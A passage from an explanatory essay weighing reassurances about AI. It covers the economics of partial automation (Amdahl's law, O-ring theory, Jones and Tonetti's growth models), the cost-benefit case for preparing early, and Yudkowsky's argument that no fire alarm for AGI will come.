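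Diffusion is also slow mainly where many people have to cooperate. An AI company using its models to improve the next ones doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adapt, and neither does a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improving AI would still run into bottlenecks outside the system. But they accept in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

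Others object to the name. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a forum post, argues that some of the future systems in the essay would think so much like people that they would be AGI or very close to it, and so would not be normal. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't count against the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, which changed nearly everything over several decades. They expressly reject the reading "nothing to see here, move along", so their essay gives little support to someone who wants to do nothing.

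### When the last 10% of a job protects workers

Economists have a related reason to expect slow change, which they call weak links. A simple version is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about speeding up computers. If AI takes over a share $p$ of the time a job requires and does that part $k$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

Suppose AI automates 90% of a job at ten times the speed. In a 40-hour week, 36 hours of work shrink to 3.6, but the other four hours don't change. The week's work now takes 7.6 hours, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining four hours would limit the speedup to ten times.

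When AI automates part of a job, the remaining work can become more valuable. Imas explains this in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* using Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The theory covers work in which every step has to go right, so the steps' chances of success multiply. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of going right, the product works 35% of the time. If AI raises nine of them to 99%, it works 82% of the time. Raising the last step to 99% would now add eight percentage points, compared with 3.5 before AI arrived, so a careful person at that step is worth more than twice as much. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) conclude in *O-Ring Automation* that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation, and that indices that add up the tasks exposed to AI overstate how many people it will displace.

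In a talk on his paper, Jones compares radiologists with Uber drivers. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating 75% of their tasks could raise their pay. A self-driving car would do everything a driver is paid for, so drivers' wages would fall.

But the last 10% protects a worker's pay more easily than it protects everyone's job. If 100 people do a job and it becomes 5.3 times as fast, 19 people can produce the same amount. All 100 keep their jobs only if customers buy 5.3 times as much. That could happen with software, since many programs have so far been too expensive for anyone to buy. It's much less likely with tax returns, because most people need only one a year, whatever the price.

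The last 10% protects workers best when it takes skill, when employers can't hand it to a smaller group of people, and when demand grows as the price falls. It gives much less protection in these cases:

- The remaining work is easy, so many more people can do it and wages fall.
- Customers accept a cheaper product without it, such as a translation that no human has checked.
- Experienced staff do it, and beginners used to do the other 90%.
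- A later model learns to do it.

The danger from a later model grows as automation nears completion. If AI did its share of the work instantly, going from 90% automation to 95% would double the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 20, and going to 99% would raise it to 100. An occupation could therefore see modest effects for years and then change quickly, even if AI improved at a steady pace. Several years of modest effects would not be good evidence that the next few will be similar.

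### Weak links in the whole economy

The same reasoning implies surprisingly small effects on economic growth. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises Jones's calculations. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy, so even free and unlimited software would make the country only somewhat richer. In one illustration, replacing all cognitive labour, counted as half of all economic inputs, raises GDP by only 19%. Under Amdahl's law, output could double if half of all work became instant, so the 19% depends heavily on how hard it is to substitute for the other half.

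Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a fuller model from US data. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation therefore grow over time, but the tasks that people still do increasingly limit total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports the result as output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth that is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) describes the result as a delay of 75 years.

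Some historical evidence supports this view. Krugman notes that electrification took a long time to deliver its full benefits and the benefits of information technology also came late. He also thinks it matters that the IT boom ended disappointingly early.

The critics mostly accept that weak links exist but disagree about how long they will last. In the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects faster automation and therefore growth of at least 30% by then. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually automates all the tasks that growth depends on, and wages then settle at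 the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) objects that some essential physical tasks may never be practical to automate.

So the economic case for calm is partly circular. Growth will be slow to accelerate if AI and robots take decades to learn the remaining tasks, but if they take five years, a model fitted to data since the 1950s may be a poor guide. A lot of disruption can also occur without showing up in GDP. Output could grow normally in a year when an occupation with 1% of the workforce disappeared.

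Jones himself warns that weak links affect harm differently from production. A factory stops if one supplier fails to deliver, but an attacker needs to find only one weak link to cause harm. Weak links are therefore a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment or explosive growth, but they don't make a cyberattack or an engineered virus less likely, and Jones thinks they may make such risks arrive sooner.

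### Preparing too early or too late

Suppose the optimists are right and there are twenty years left. That still wouldn't show that people should wait. Whether to prepare now depends on the chance $p$ that the danger arrives before a later effort could be ready, the loss $L$ it would cause, the fraction $e$ of that loss that preparation would prevent, and the cost $C$ of preparing. Acting now is worthwhile if

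$$p \times e \times L > C$$

If a $10 billion programme would prevent a tenth of a $500 billion loss, its expected savings exceed its cost whenever the loss is more than 20% likely. Someone could therefore think the loss unlikely and still support the programme.

Preparing too early has drawbacks. Governments could write rules for a kind of AI that developers soon abandon, or delay useful products. Conversable Economist suggests that faster medical research might matter more than AI's effect on growth, so delays could lead to avoidable deaths. False alarms also reduce trust. Dario Amodei said at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. If it hasn't by January 2027, people will have a reason to discount his next warning.

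The harm from preparing too late is harder to limit because some losses are irreversible. Jones gives a rough calculation using $10 million, a figure economists use for what people will pay to avoid one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head, or about 5% of GDP a year over two decades. The calculation leaves out how well the spending would work, and Jones suggests spending much less, about $100 billion a year for the United States. Over twenty years that comes to roughly $6,000 per American, which on the same valuation is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.06 percentage points.

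Jones, an economist, expects slow growth but still wants people to use the years of delay caused by weak links to prepare for inequality, political change and catastrophic risks.

People who plan to wait also need a warning that comes early enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they won't get one that everyone accepts. He begins with a psychology experiment in which 75% of people who were alone when smoke entered the room reported it, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expects no AI result to do the same, because experts could still disagree about what it meant, and each would see the others staying calm.

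Events since then partly support Yudkowsky's argument. Anthropic set an early-warning threshold for automated research in advance, but METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it when the company had not announced this. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with Yudkowsky about most of the dangers, have also argued that we might not know whether someone had built AGI even afterwards. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for particular dangers. A bank can decide now to change its defences when a model completes a specified attack in a test, whether or not anyone agrees that the model is AGI. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were planning to turn their agent leaderboard into an early-warning system of this kind.

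Other critics think talk of AGI draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Quillette makes this complaint about AGI hyperbole, and Hanna and Bender have criticised the term itself. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage. Attention and money are limited, so a parliament that spent a whole session on superintelligence might well neglect deepfakes. These critics don't find AI's current limits reassuring, because they think it is already doing damage despite them.

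The two concerns also share some remedies. If Meta had required a person to approve changes of account ownership, scammers would have found it harder to steal the accounts, and the same rule would limit what a much more capable agent could do. Regular reliability tests and mandatory incident reports would also help with both. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach, which they call resilience, because it doesn't require anyone to predict which harm will come first.

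### Questions to ask about a reassurance

- Which function does AI lack, and which model failed which test on what date?
- Would most people pass the same test?
- Why should the gap last, and for how many years?
- Which harm does the speaker rule out, and does that harm really require the missing function?
- Who could misuse the abilities AI already has without waiting for anyone else to adapt?
- How long would preparation take, and what warning would come before it was too late to start?
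- What result in the next two years would change the speaker's mind?
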